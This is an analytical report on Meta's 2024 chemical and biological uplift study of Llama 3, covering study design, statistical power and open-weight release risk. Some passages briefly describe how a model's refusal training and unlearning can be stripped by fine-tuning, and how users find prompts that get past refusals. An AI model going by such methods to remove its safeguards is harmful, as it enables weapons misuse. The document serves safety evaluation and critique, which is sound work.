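# Meta's chemical and biological uplift testing for the Llama models

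## What uplift testing is and why it matters for downloadable models

Meta introduced the Llama family of large language models in 2023 and let people download the models and run them on their own machines. This meant that people planning an attack could also get a capable model. In 2024, Meta tested whether Llama 3 would help people plan chemical or biological attacks. Teams wrote plans for fictitious attacks, some with Llama 3 and the internet, others with the internet alone. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model family, reported "no significant uplift" from the model and judged the risk of releasing it to be low. Meta released its largest Llama 3 model the same month as the paper.

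### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much access to an AI model improves a person's performance at a task over what they could do without it. An uplift study measures this by comparing people who have the model with a control group who have only existing resources, usually the internet. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always support. People with a model can perform the same as people without one, or worse.

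Uplift tests need a control group because language models learn largely from public text. If a model recites something a web search would find in a minute, an attacker who has the model is hardly better off. A tester who only asks a model dangerous questions and counts the answers will therefore overstate the danger. The test should measure marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds to what exists anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) applied this reasoning to downloadable models, and argued that analysts should also account for existing defences and expect them to change as the threat does.

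Measured uplift depends on the baseline, which is what the control group can use. Suppose 10 in 100 people finish a task with the web alone, and 12 in 100 finish it with the web and a new model. The uplift is two percentage points, or a factor of 1.2. If a rival company then publishes an equally good model and the testers let the control group use it, 12 in 100 finish in both groups and the uplift is zero. The new model hasn't changed, and more people can do the task than before either model existed.

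Developers have chosen different baselines for measuring uplift. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body whose members include Meta, compared the companies' rules as of May 2025. Anthropic compared its models with the online resources available in 2023 and OpenAI with the tools available in 2021, while Amazon and Meta used whatever was publicly available at the time of testing. The brief criticizes both approaches because a moving baseline can hide a dangerous rise in what people can do in absolute terms, and a fixed one becomes outdated.

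A moving baseline deserves more suspicion for downloadable models, because each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rated the Beam language model's contribution to biological-weapons capability as immaterial compared with the open models already in circulation. That may well be right about Beam, but small additions from successive releases can compound into a large increase even when each looks acceptable, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Their framework is joint work by Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes models for download, so it does not come from opponents of open release.

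There is also no agreed answer to how much uplift is too much. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) defines "material uplift" as an increase in an adversary's capability beyond what other public research and tools allow, and limits it to scenarios with at least 100 casualties. Most companies write "significant" or "meaningful" without defining the word. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers then have to use their own judgement.

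### Open weights

A language model consists mainly of its weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model produces useful text. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers and give users access through an app or a programming interface, while developers of open-weight models release the weights for public download. People often loosely call open-weight models open source, although the release generally leaves out the training data and training software.

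Tse and colleagues list several good reasons to publish weights: outside researchers can inspect the model directly, organisations can run it without sending sensitive data elsewhere, developers can adapt it to languages that the large companies neglect, and the technology does not stay with a handful of firms. They accept that these benefits may outweigh the added risk. An uplift test for an open model therefore has to show that the added risk is small enough to be worth taking, not that it is zero. Three features of open release make this harder to show than for a closed model.

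The most obvious reason uplift testing matters for downloadable models is that their release cannot be undone. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but cannot withdraw them once there are copies on machines it does not control. If testers underestimate the uplift from a closed model, the company can still add a filter or shut the service down. The uplift a model provides can also change after release. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), points out that software which lets a model plan and use outside tools can make it more capable than the model alone. The same weights may therefore be more useful to an attacker a year after release.

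The developer also cannot see what people ask a downloaded model or what it answers. It therefore cannot notice a user who makes worrying requests week after week, close that user's account, or trace an attack to a person afterwards. Tse and colleagues propose watching for indirect signs, such as patterns of abuse on comparable closed services, but admit that these do not fully make up for the missing information. Because most use of a downloaded model goes unseen, a lack of known incidents is weak evidence of safety, which makes Meta's 2024 judgement hard to check against experience.

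Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can train that behaviour out again. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough to do it. Methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge have held up little better. Researchers defeated leading ones by training the model further on as few as ten unrelated examples. Keeping hazardous material out of the training data is a more durable defence, though a user can still give the model the missing documents later. Testing a model with its refusals intact therefore reveals little about the most a capable person could get out of its weights, which is the relevant measure.

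Tse and colleagues think that only well-resourced groups have the computing power and skill to seriously retrain the largest models. They also point out that this limit is weaker than it sounds, because one such group can strip the safeguards and post the result for everyone else. Large models are also getting easier to run. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

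Closed models can be misused too. Users find prompts that get past their refusals, and some companies sell retraining as a service, which can override a model's safeguards even though the model never leaves the company's servers. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* therefore asks analysts to examine how well a closed model's defences work and not to assume that they do. But the developer of a closed model can still respond to misuse after release. Because so little can be done once a model's weights are published, OpenAI's 2025 paper on its own open-weight model, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, gave more weight than earlier OpenAI releases had to the harm a model adds over existing technology, which is the comparison an uplift study makes.

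### Why chemical and biological weapons

Companies test for many kinds of misuse, but they give chemical and biological weapons special attention. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the main reasons in its aims, which are to keep models from advancing weapons development, including pandemic-scale threats, and to keep such capabilities away from novices. An infectious agent can spread far beyond the site of an attack, and a chemical agent, though not contagious, can still kill many people at once. The materials and equipment for biological weapons also overlap heavily with those of ordinary research, as Chan and colleagues note, which makes misuse hard to tell from legitimate work.

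In 2023 a White House executive order called for evaluations of whether AI could lower the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. Meta adds explosives to that list and abbreviates it as CBRNE, but its uplift study covered only chemical and biological threats. By May 2025, according to the Frontier Model Forum, the safety rules of six large developers had converged on roughly the same concern, that a model could significantly help people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon.

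The stress on untrained people is based on the view that a lack of expertise has held attackers back. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites, mentions the challenges of expertise and organisation in its subtitle. Some of that expertise is written down, but the rest is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing something repeatedly, preferably beside someone who already can. A cook who has read a recipe for puff pastry knows the procedure and may still fail at it several times. Language models plainly supply written knowledge, but whether they supply enough tacit knowledge to matter is the largest open dispute in this field.

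AI models do very well on written biology tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions within their own specialties. Novices can make use of some of this ability. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) gave people without a biology background a series of computer-based and written tasks, and those with AI models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet.

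Results from laboratory work have so far been different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in a real laboratory with 153 novices, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught either group the techniques. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, roughly as one would expect if the hard part was seeing how to perform the hand movements.

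The models may still have helped, since people in the AI group were further along at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance of success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a slight hindrance to a more than doubled success rate. The models also date from mid-2025, and later ones are considerably better. According to a later analysis reported by Chan and colleagues, the field overstates the tacit-knowledge barrier, and current models can accurately guide a user through a hazardous laboratory procedure. But a novice could still fail with accurate guidance, and the trial is the only one of these studies in which researchers observed novices trying.

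Participants in Meta's 2024 study wrote plans, so the study tested knowledge rather than practical skill. Even if the model had improved the plans, that would not have shown that anyone could carry them out. The lack of improvement also does not rule out that the model could help with lab work, where a novice may gain most from asking what went wrong in a particular attempt.

### Meta's releases

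The models that matter here came out over two and a half years.

- April 2024: Llama 3, open weights.
- July 2024: Llama 3.1, open weights, including a 405-billion-parameter model that was the largest of the family. Meta published the uplift result alongside it.
- April 2025: Llama 4, open weights.
- April 2026: Muse Spark, closed. Fortune (2026) described it as mainly an in-house tool for the time being, and it powered Meta's own assistant, Meta AI.
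- October 2026: Muse Spark Open, open weights. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the downloadable version of Muse Spark 1.2, a later model than the one from April.

Meta had begun moving back towards open weights before Muse Spark Open. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reported the August release of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough for a laptop. But Meta is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder proprietary, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

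Whether Meta's tests can justify an irreversible release depends, for Llama 3.1, largely on one experiment with a model that later systems have far surpassed. The question is harder to answer for Muse Spark Open. Meta rated the original Muse Spark as likely high risk in the chemical and biological domain before safeguards, and its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* found the remaining risk acceptable for deployment within Meta AI. Meta runs that service and can change it, but people can use a downloaded copy without it.

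## How Meta ran the Llama 3 uplift studies

Meta reported two uplift tests of Llama 3 in 2024 but published almost nothing about the first. On April 18, it released the first Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with a model card, a document that describes a model for the people who download it. According to the card, Meta repeatedly tested the safety of the model's answers related to CBRNE weapons during training and had outside CBRNE experts run an uplift test. The experts assessed whether the model could provide accurate expert knowledge and lower the barriers to misuse, compared with what people can achieve through web search.

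Web search is a sensible baseline, but the card doesn't give the method, the result, or the number of people involved. It is also unclear whether the experts used the model themselves or judged what less skilled people did with it. Those would be very different tests, because novices, unlike experts, often don't know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. The missing result is odd, since the same card reports one for cybersecurity, where Llama 3 behaved about as safely as models of similar coding ability, or more safely. Meta released the weights, so the experts presumably found nothing it considered disqualifying, but outsiders have no evidence to assess.

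The next release needed a new test in any case. The April models could handle about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and Meta had not built them to use tools. Llama 3.1, released in July, could handle 128,000 tokens, enough for several long scientific papers, and could use tools such as web search. Its largest version had 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* covers these newer models, which it calls Llama 3, and describes the second uplift test in five paragraphs.

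### Preparing the July study

Other researchers had already worked out the basic design, as *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) recounts. In a 2023 classroom exercise, three small groups of students without scientific training used chatbots to explore how someone might plan a biological attack. The organisers concluded that language models would make dangerous agents widely accessible, but they had no comparison group using only the internet. The research organisation RAND included such a group in a later study of 45 people, as did OpenAI in a study of 100, half of them with doctorates in biology and half undergraduates. Neither study found a statistically significant uplift. Meta's study closely resembles RAND's, in which teams wrote attack plans with or without a language model and the plans were scored.

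Meta developed its study with a group of CBRNE experts and first ran a pilot, a small preliminary version that shows whether a test can work at all. If the task is so hard that every team scores close to zero, for example, nobody can tell from the scores whether the model helped. Meta reports that it used the pilot to validate the design, but doesn't describe any resulting changes or say whether the pilot and the April test were the same study.

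The pilot included a power analysis. Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. To calculate it, researchers need to know how much scores vary between teams, which a pilot can show, and choose the smallest improvement they want to detect. The more the scores vary, or the smaller that improvement, the more teams they need. Meta said the analysis ensured that the sample was large enough, but it did not publish the number of teams or the smallest improvement it wanted to detect. Without the second figure, readers cannot tell what size of effect the sample was meant to detect.

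### Participants and teams

Meta recruited people based on their previous experience in relevant areas of science or operations and put them in teams of two. Members of low-skill teams had no formal training, while members of moderate-skill teams had some formal training and practical experience in science or operations. It is unclear what relevant experience the untrained recruits would have had, so Meta may have used people's backgrounds mainly to sort them into the two levels.

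These two levels reflect Meta's view of whom a language model might make more dangerous. *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024), a Meta post that accompanied the July release, explains that the company concentrated on threats from low- and moderate-skilled actors, in line with research on other leading models. Testing both levels makes sense because someone with no training may be unable to use accurate advice, so a study of beginners alone could miss help that a person with a little laboratory experience would get.

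Meta does not explain why people worked in pairs. An attack plan requires both scientific and practical knowledge. Two people can divide the work and catch each other's mistakes, which is probably closer to how a small group would operate. The drawback is that each pair produces one plan, so a study that recruits 100 people has only 50 results to analyse.

Two people who have never studied science or worked in security would form a low-skill team. Ideally, Meta would choose at random which teams work with Llama 3 and which work without it, because the two groups are then unlikely to differ much in talent or motivation. If the more capable teams ended up without the model, they could do as well as the teams that had it, and the results would not show a real benefit.

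Meta wrote only that it "assigned" each team to a condition. It may well have done so at random, since random assignment is normal in uplift studies. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 people who run such studies, and 15 of the 16 studies they discussed were randomized trials.

Each team worked either with the model or without it. Meta used a different design for a hacking study reported in the same paper. There, 62 internal volunteers, half experts and half novices, attempted one challenge with only the internet and then a similar one with Llama 3 405B as well. Testing the same people twice removes the effect of differences between individuals, but they may do better the second time because of practice. Using separate teams avoids that problem, but the results are noisier.

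Because Meta used separate teams, it could measure only how much the model helps people write a plan from scratch. It could not have detected a benefit to an attacker who drafts a plan alone and then asks the model to improve it. A later study by Amazon and its partner Nemesys Insights, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, measured both kinds of help. For at least one type of weapon, the model improved plans in one case and made them worse in the other.

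### The planning exercise

Dana and Luis receive a fictitious scenario and have six hours to write an operational plan for either a chemical or a biological attack. The plan has to cover acquiring the agent, producing it, turning it into a weapon and delivering it. Someone who gets stuck at any of these stages can't carry out an attack, so testing only one stage could give a misleading picture of what a person could do. Peppin and colleagues similarly describe biological risk in general as a chain in which access to information is only an early link.

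Meta wrote the scenarios to draw out detail on three difficulties: obtaining restricted materials, following laboratory procedures in practice, and avoiding detection (operational security). Without those details, a team could submit a plausible outline based on an encyclopedia article, leaving little for a model to improve.

Meta does not explain the six-hour limit either. Giving both groups the same amount of time is useful because a model that saves people time should then lead to more complete plans. But it is hard to know whether a six-hour test overstates or understates how much a model would help a real attacker. An attacker could spend months reading, and the advantage of a fast assistant might shrink over that time. However, six hours is not long to learn how to get good answers from a model, and a patient attacker could keep going back to it as problems came up.

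The control teams had only internet-based resources. The model teams had the internet as well as Llama 3, because a real attacker with a model would still use web search, and because this made the model the main difference between the groups. Meta did not say whether control teams could use other chatbots, several of which were available online by 2024. It wrote only of "internet-based resources" and a "web-only" condition, whereas for its hacking study it specified that people in the first stage had the internet but no language model. If control teams used a rival chatbot, the study compared Llama 3 with its competitors, which would make a small difference much more likely.

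Suppose Dana and Luis are in the model group. Their version of Llama 3 comes with several tools:

- **Web search**, including the ability to read PDF files.
- **Retrieval-augmented generation**, in which software looks through a store of documents for passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model along with it. Meta filled the store with hundreds of scientific papers that it had found by keyword search.
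- **Code execution**, through the programming language Python and the calculation service Wolfram Alpha.

When Dana asks about a scientific problem, the system can find a relevant passage in the library, and Llama 3 can explain it in simpler language. Luis can have the model run a calculation where it might otherwise guess the answer. A control pair could find many of the same papers but would have to search for them, read them and do the calculations themselves.

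The tools are among the strongest parts of the design. Evaluators use them to help bring out a model's full ability, which is called elicitation, and people who download a model can add tools of their own. The tools therefore make a finding of no uplift more convincing.

A positive finding would have been harder to interpret, because the model teams had both Llama 3 and a ready-made library, while the control teams had neither. Meta says in its post that it examined how tools could help an attacker, but it reported no separate results for teams with and without them. Meta also does not say in its description whether the model's refusals were active during the exercise, which matters at least as much as the tools.

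The description also doesn't mention any training in how to use the model. Paskov and colleagues list differences in AI literacy, or skill at using AI systems, as one of the main difficulties of uplift studies, and they list bringing participants to a similar level as one of the remedies. Suppose Luis has used a chatbot once or twice. He might ask one broad question, get a bland answer and go back to a search engine. With an hour of practice, he might learn to break a problem into parts and question the model about each one. The study would then measure how much the model helps a practised user, who is the more worrying case. If Meta did not train its participants, its results could understate how much the model helps someone who uses these systems every day.

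### Scoring the plans

After six hours, Dana and Luis hand in their plan. Specialists in biology, chemistry and operational planning score each of its four stages on criteria that include scientific accuracy, detail, avoidance of detection, and the probability of scientific and operational success.

The criteria balance each other. Scoring accuracy alone would favour vague plans, which may contain no errors because they contain so little detail. A plan with excellent science can still fail if the planners attract attention while buying supplies, so the panel included people who understand operations. The probability scores are the most subjective because nobody will try the plans. Experts can only estimate the chances of success, and good experts may disagree widely.

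Meta used a Delphi process to reduce this disagreement. In a typical Delphi process, experts first score the work separately. An organiser then shows them the range of scores and the reasons for them, usually without names so that nobody defers to the most senior person. The experts revise their scores and repeat the process until the scores settle. Suppose one scientist gives a stage of Dana and Luis's plan 7 out of 10, while another gives it 2 because she has noticed a basic error. After reading her explanation, the first scientist lowers his score to 3.

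The process works well in that case. But if she was wrong about the error, the panel could agree on a score that is too low, and their agreement would make it look reliable. Readers could judge this risk better if they knew how far apart the experts were at the start. Meta does not report this, the number of experts, or the number of rounds.

Finally, Meta combined the stage scores into one score for each plan, which gives the study a single main comparison. If researchers test 20 separate scores at the usual 5% threshold, they can expect about one to look significant by chance even if the model has no effect. But combining scores can hide a real effect. Suppose a typical control plan gets 4 out of 10 at every stage, and Llama 3 raises the score for one stage to 6. If Meta took a simple average, the total would rise only from 4 to 4.5, and ordinary variation between teams could easily hide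 the change.

A simple average would also treat the stages as interchangeable. A plan with scores of 8, 8, 8 and 0 has the same average as a plan with 6 at every stage, even though one stage of the first plan cannot work. Meta does not say how it combined the scores or weighted the stages. Amazon's researchers kept the scores separate and adjusted their statistical tests for the number of comparisons. With separate scores, they could see, for example, that their model had improved the operational side of some chemical plans without improving the science.

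### Details missing from the paper

The study's outline is clear enough for another team to build something similar, but not to repeat the study exactly or fully judge how well Meta carried it out. Amazon's study is a useful comparison because its design was similar. Non-experts wrote attack plans with or without a model, and specialists scored them.

| Design fact | Meta's study (2024) | Amazon's study (2026) |
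|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number not given | 527 across four types of weapon |
| Skill level | No formal training, or some training and practical experience | For chemical and biological plans, at least one relevant college course but no completed major |
| Assignment to groups | Method not given | Roughly balanced by experience with language models |
| Scoring experts | Three fields named, number not given | 12 chemical and 12 biological specialists, plus 32 operational experts shared across all types |
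| Scores per plan | Not given | Between four and six experts scored each plan |
| Did experts know who had the model? | Not given | No |
| Handling of disagreement | Delphi process, number of rounds not given | An extra expert when scores differed by a set amount |
| Result that would count as uplift | Not given | A statistically significant rise of at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans |

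After the number of teams, the most serious of these omissions is whether the experts knew which plans came from teams with the model. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous might score those plans higher, and a sceptic might score them lower. The standard protection is blinding, which means not telling the experts which plans are which. It may not work perfectly here, because a practised reader can sometimes recognise a chatbot's prose.

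Participants' motivation is another gap. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers who test people for comparison to explain how they encouraged participants to do well, for example with payments for high scores. A real attacker cares a great deal about the outcome, but Dana and Luis may be tired by the fifth hour. Without a reason to keep trying, they may stop asking the model questions that would have improved their plan.

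The standard from McCaslin and colleagues appeared a year after Meta's study and was written mainly for automated tests, so it would be unfair to fault Meta for not following it. There are also good reasons to keep some information private. A detailed scenario or a high-scoring plan could help an attacker, and McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such material out of public reports and giving it to an independent body. But the number of teams, the method of assignment and the number of Delphi rounds would not help anyone build a weapon. McCaslin and colleagues include a sample passage that describes a panel of eight experts and a three-round Delphi process in a couple of sentences. Meta gave the number of participants in its hacking study on the same page as its account of the chemical and biological study, so it had no general policy of withholding such figures.

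### The finding and Meta's conclusion

Meta found that teams with Llama 3 did not score significantly better than teams with only the internet, either overall or when it analyzed parts of the data separately. The breakdowns it names are by model (the 70-billion- and 405-billion-parameter versions) and by type of weapon (chemical or biological).

Breakdowns like these are a check on the overall result. If only the larger model had helped, averaging the results for both models could have hidden the difference. But each breakdown uses fewer teams, so it is less likely to detect a real effect. Meta presents these two breakdowns as examples, and there may have been others. It does not mention comparing low-skill and moderate-skill teams, which is surprising because it built the study around those two levels. That comparison would have tested, for example, whether a model helped people with some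 training but not beginners.

According to the paper, Meta also designed the study to produce qualitative results, but it published none. Even a short account of how teams used the model would have helped readers interpret the scores. If most teams abandoned it after an hour, the scores would be weaker evidence about Llama 3 than if they had relied on it all day and still done no better.

Amazon's researchers ran this kind of study on an unreleased model of their own. Like Meta, they found no material uplift for chemical or biological plans, but they did find it for radiological ones. This offers some reassurance that a planning study with expert scores can detect uplift, at least when it has hundreds of participants. Amazon then added safeguards, and when it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded its limits. Meta's July study did not cover radiological weapons.

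Meta described the July study more broadly in its post and in the model card for *Llama 3.1 8B*, the smallest new model. Both describe the study as testing whether Llama could help people "plan or carry out" attacks, although participants only planned them. The post also reports that Meta had not detected a "meaningful" uplift, while the paper uses the word "significant". In statistics, a significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce, whereas a meaningful difference is one large enough to matter. A study with too few participants can miss a meaningful difference. The model card, which many people who download the model will see first, does not include a result.

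After discussing the results with CBRNE experts, Meta concluded that there was a low risk that releasing the models would increase "ecosystem risk" from chemical or biological attacks. The term seems to mean the danger from all sources together, including information and tools people already have. Meta did not identify the experts, say whether they were the same people who had helped design the study, or explain what they did to validate the findings. It published the paper on July 23, 2024, the day it introduced the models, so outside researchers had no chance to question the study before the weights were public.

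## What "no significant uplift" does and does not show

In a single paragraph, Meta went from a statistical result, "no significant uplift", to the judgement that releasing the models carried a low risk. How well the result supports that judgement depends on the size of the study. A study of a thousand teams that found no significant uplift would come close to ruling out a harmful effect, but Meta would learn very little from the same result in a study of ten.

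### Significance, power and effect size

A significance test starts from the assumption that the model makes no difference, which statisticians call the null hypothesis. Researchers then calculate how often chance alone would produce a gap between the groups at least as large as the one they saw. If this probability, called the p-value, is below a threshold, usually 5%, they call the difference statistically significant.

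A high p-value cannot show that there is no effect, because its calculation assumes there is none. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, explains that a high p-value means only that the data would be unsurprising if there were no effect. The same data might be just as unsurprising if there were one. According to Halsey, about half of scientific papers mistakenly report a non-significant result as no effect. Meta's phrase "no significant uplift" avoids that mistake and describes the test correctly. But a judgement of low risk needs evidence for the stronger claim that any uplift is small.

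How much a non-significant result supports that claim depends on the study's power, which is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, which leaves a one-in-five chance of missing an effect of that size. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) traces this convention to the statistician Jacob Cohen, who treated a false alarm as about four times as serious as a missed effect.

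That weighting looks wrong for a test of dangerous capabilities. A false alarm leads to a delay and perhaps a second study, while a missed effect could lead the developer to publish weights it cannot take back. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) similarly argues that missed effects may be much more harmful than false alarms when a test is meant as a warning. Naqvi and colleagues suggest a power of 90% or 95% when missing a real effect would have severe consequences. Meta doesn't say what power it used.

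Power also depends on the size of the effect. Researchers often express this as *d*, the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from team to team. If the standard deviation is 2 points and the model raises the average score by 1 point, *d* is 0.5. By Cohen's convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

### A worked example

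The numbers in this example are an illustration and not Meta's. Suppose experts score each plan from 0 to 10, the standard deviation is 2 points, and half of the teams have the model. For 80% power at the usual 5% threshold, the number of teams needed is:

teams per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because the formula squares *d*, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many teams.

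| True improvement | *d* | Teams per group | People in total, working in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 points | 0.8 | 25 | 100 |
| 1 point | 0.5 | 63 | 252 |
| 0.4 points | 0.2 | 392 | 1,568 |

A study with 20 teams per group would need 80 people, and the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be a *d* of about 0.9, or 1.8 points. If the model improved plans by 1 point, the study would miss it about two times in three. A 1-point improvement is 10% of the scale, which is the minimum for material uplift in Amazon's study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*.

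A confidence interval shows this uncertainty by giving the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data. Suppose the 20 teams with the model score 0.8 points higher on average than the 20 without it. The p-value is about 0.2, so the difference is not significant. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.4 to 2.0 points, which includes a slight hindrance, no effect, and an improvement twice as large as Amazon's minimum. The researchers could truthfully report no significant uplift, but the interval would show that they had not settled the question.

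Researchers who want to show that an effect is small can use an equivalence test. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure, in which researchers choose the smallest effect that would matter and then test whether the data rule out effects that large. They can do this by checking whether a 90% confidence interval stays inside the limits they chose. For uplift, only the upper limit matters, because a model that makes attack plans worse is not a danger.

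With 20 teams per group, the 90% interval extends a little over 1 point on either side of the observed difference. Even if both groups had the same average score, the study would narrowly fail to rule out a 1-point improvement. With 50 teams per group, the study would have an 80% chance of ruling out that improvement if the model had no effect. Meta does not report an equivalence test.

### Splitting the teams into subgroups

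Splitting the teams into subgroups can greatly reduce a study's statistical power, so Meta's breakdowns by model size and weapon type may support the main result less than they appear to. Suppose the illustrative study has 63 teams per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point improvement, and the teams divide evenly at every split.

| Comparison | Teams with the model | Teams without it | Chance of detecting a 1-point improvement | Improvement it could reliably detect |
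|---|---|---|---|---|
| All teams | 63 | 63 | 80% | 1.0 point |
| One model size | About 32 | 63 | 63% | 1.2 points |
| One weapon type | About 32 | About 32 | 51% | 1.4 points |
| One weapon type and skill level | About 16 | About 16 | 29% | 2.0 points |
| One weapon type, skill level and model size | About 8 | About 16 | 21% | 2.4 points |

Splitting by model size has a smaller effect on the chance of detecting the improvement, because every team without a model can serve as a comparison for both versions. Splitting by weapon type divides both groups, and the chance falls to about 50%. In the case shown in the last row, the study would miss a 1-point improvement almost four times in five.

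Testing whether an effect differs between subgroups is even harder. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses* gives the example of a cancer trial that needs 240 patients to detect a treatment's overall benefit, but 898 to find out whether the benefit depends on the type of tumour. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* warns that these tests can create a false sense that an effect is consistent across subgroups, because trials rarely have enough patients for them.

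The actual differences in Meta's subgroups would be more informative than whether each was significant. Meta's summary is consistent with all of them being close to zero, which would be somewhat reassuring. It is also consistent with teams using Llama 3 scoring higher in every subgroup, but never by enough to reach significance, which would be a reason to run a larger study.

### The numbers Meta did not publish

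*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* does not give the number of participants, the average scores, the spread of scores, or any p-value or confidence interval for the chemical and biological study. For the hacking study, it lists 62 volunteers but reports the result only as "insignificant uplift", without the completion rates.

If Meta had recruited 62 people for the chemical and biological study as well, they would have formed 31 teams, or about 15 per group. A study of that size could have reliably detected only effects with a *d* of about 1 or more, and in the worked example a *d* of 1 is a 2-point improvement on a 10-point scale. There is no evidence that Meta's study was this small, and it may have been much larger.

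Meta's main answer to this concern is its power analysis, which it says ensured a sufficient sample. This counts in Meta's favour, since many researchers choose a sample size without one. However, a power analysis relies on a forecast, which can be wrong. Hong and colleagues planned their laboratory trial to have 90% power, assuming that about 19% of the internet-only group and 40% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. Only 5 to 7% of each group did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists and experienced forecasters had also expected far more people to succeed.

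Meta's design was less exposed to this problem. Hong and colleagues' main outcome was pass or fail, so the many participants who failed all counted the same, whether they had nearly succeeded or barely started. Meta's experts gave every plan a score, which preserves those differences. But Meta's study would still have lost statistical power if scores varied more between teams than they had in its pilot.

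Naqvi and colleagues advise against basing the target effect on the effect seen in a pilot. A pilot with a handful of teams can show a large effect by chance, and researchers who plan around that effect will recruit too few teams to detect a smaller but still worrying one. Meta does not explain how it chose its target effect.

Three figures would resolve most of the uncertainty about what "no significant uplift" shows: the number of teams in each group, the difference in their average scores, and the confidence interval around that difference.

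### How well a written plan measures ability

Even a large study with a narrow confidence interval would have measured only the quality of written plans, which could overstate or understate how dangerous a model is.

Plans may overstate the danger because laboratory work is hard and the people writing the plans don't have to do any. A model that adds correct technical detail may raise the experts' scores for a plan without making the people who wrote it any better at laboratory work. Novices gained far more from AI models on the computer-based tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* than in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial.

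Six hours is short, so the plans could also understate the danger, but two studies of earlier models suggest that a longer deadline would not necessarily have changed Meta's result. RAND gave its teams up to 80 hours per member over seven weeks and found no significant difference. OpenAI gave its participants five hours to answer a series of questions, and only 2 of 100 failed to finish.

The more serious limitation is that Meta's participants only made plans, so they never had a failed experiment to ask the model about. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group successfully grew cells about six days sooner on average, and in fewer attempts. A planning exercise cannot measure this kind of help.

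A model that provides no uplift in planning could still provide uplift in the laboratory. In Hong and colleagues' study, models gave participants useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, a hands-on task. The models helped less with a DNA-assembly task that depended more on planning, because participants first had to choose the right materials and the models often gave wrong answers. These results complicate the reasonable argument that a model that cannot improve a plan is unlikely to improve practical work, since a plan consists of information, which is what language models are best at providing.

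People may also fail to get the most out of a model. In the study of computer-based tasks, AI models working alone often outperformed the novices using them. A test with human participants may therefore realistically measure what an average user would gain, but it could miss the unusually persistent user who matters most for security.

### Studies that published numbers

Other uplift studies had many of the same weaknesses as Meta's, but their authors gave readers more to work with.

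| Study | Task | Participants | Result with a model, compared with the internet alone | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024 | Attack planning | 15 teams | No significant difference in how workable the plans were | p = 0.64 |
| OpenAI, January 2024 | Written questions | 100 people | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for experts and 0.25 for students | Not significant after correction |
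| Los Alamos, December 2025 | Laboratory work | 10 people | 3 of 5 succeeded on the first attempt, compared with 1 of 5 | Too few people for a useful test |
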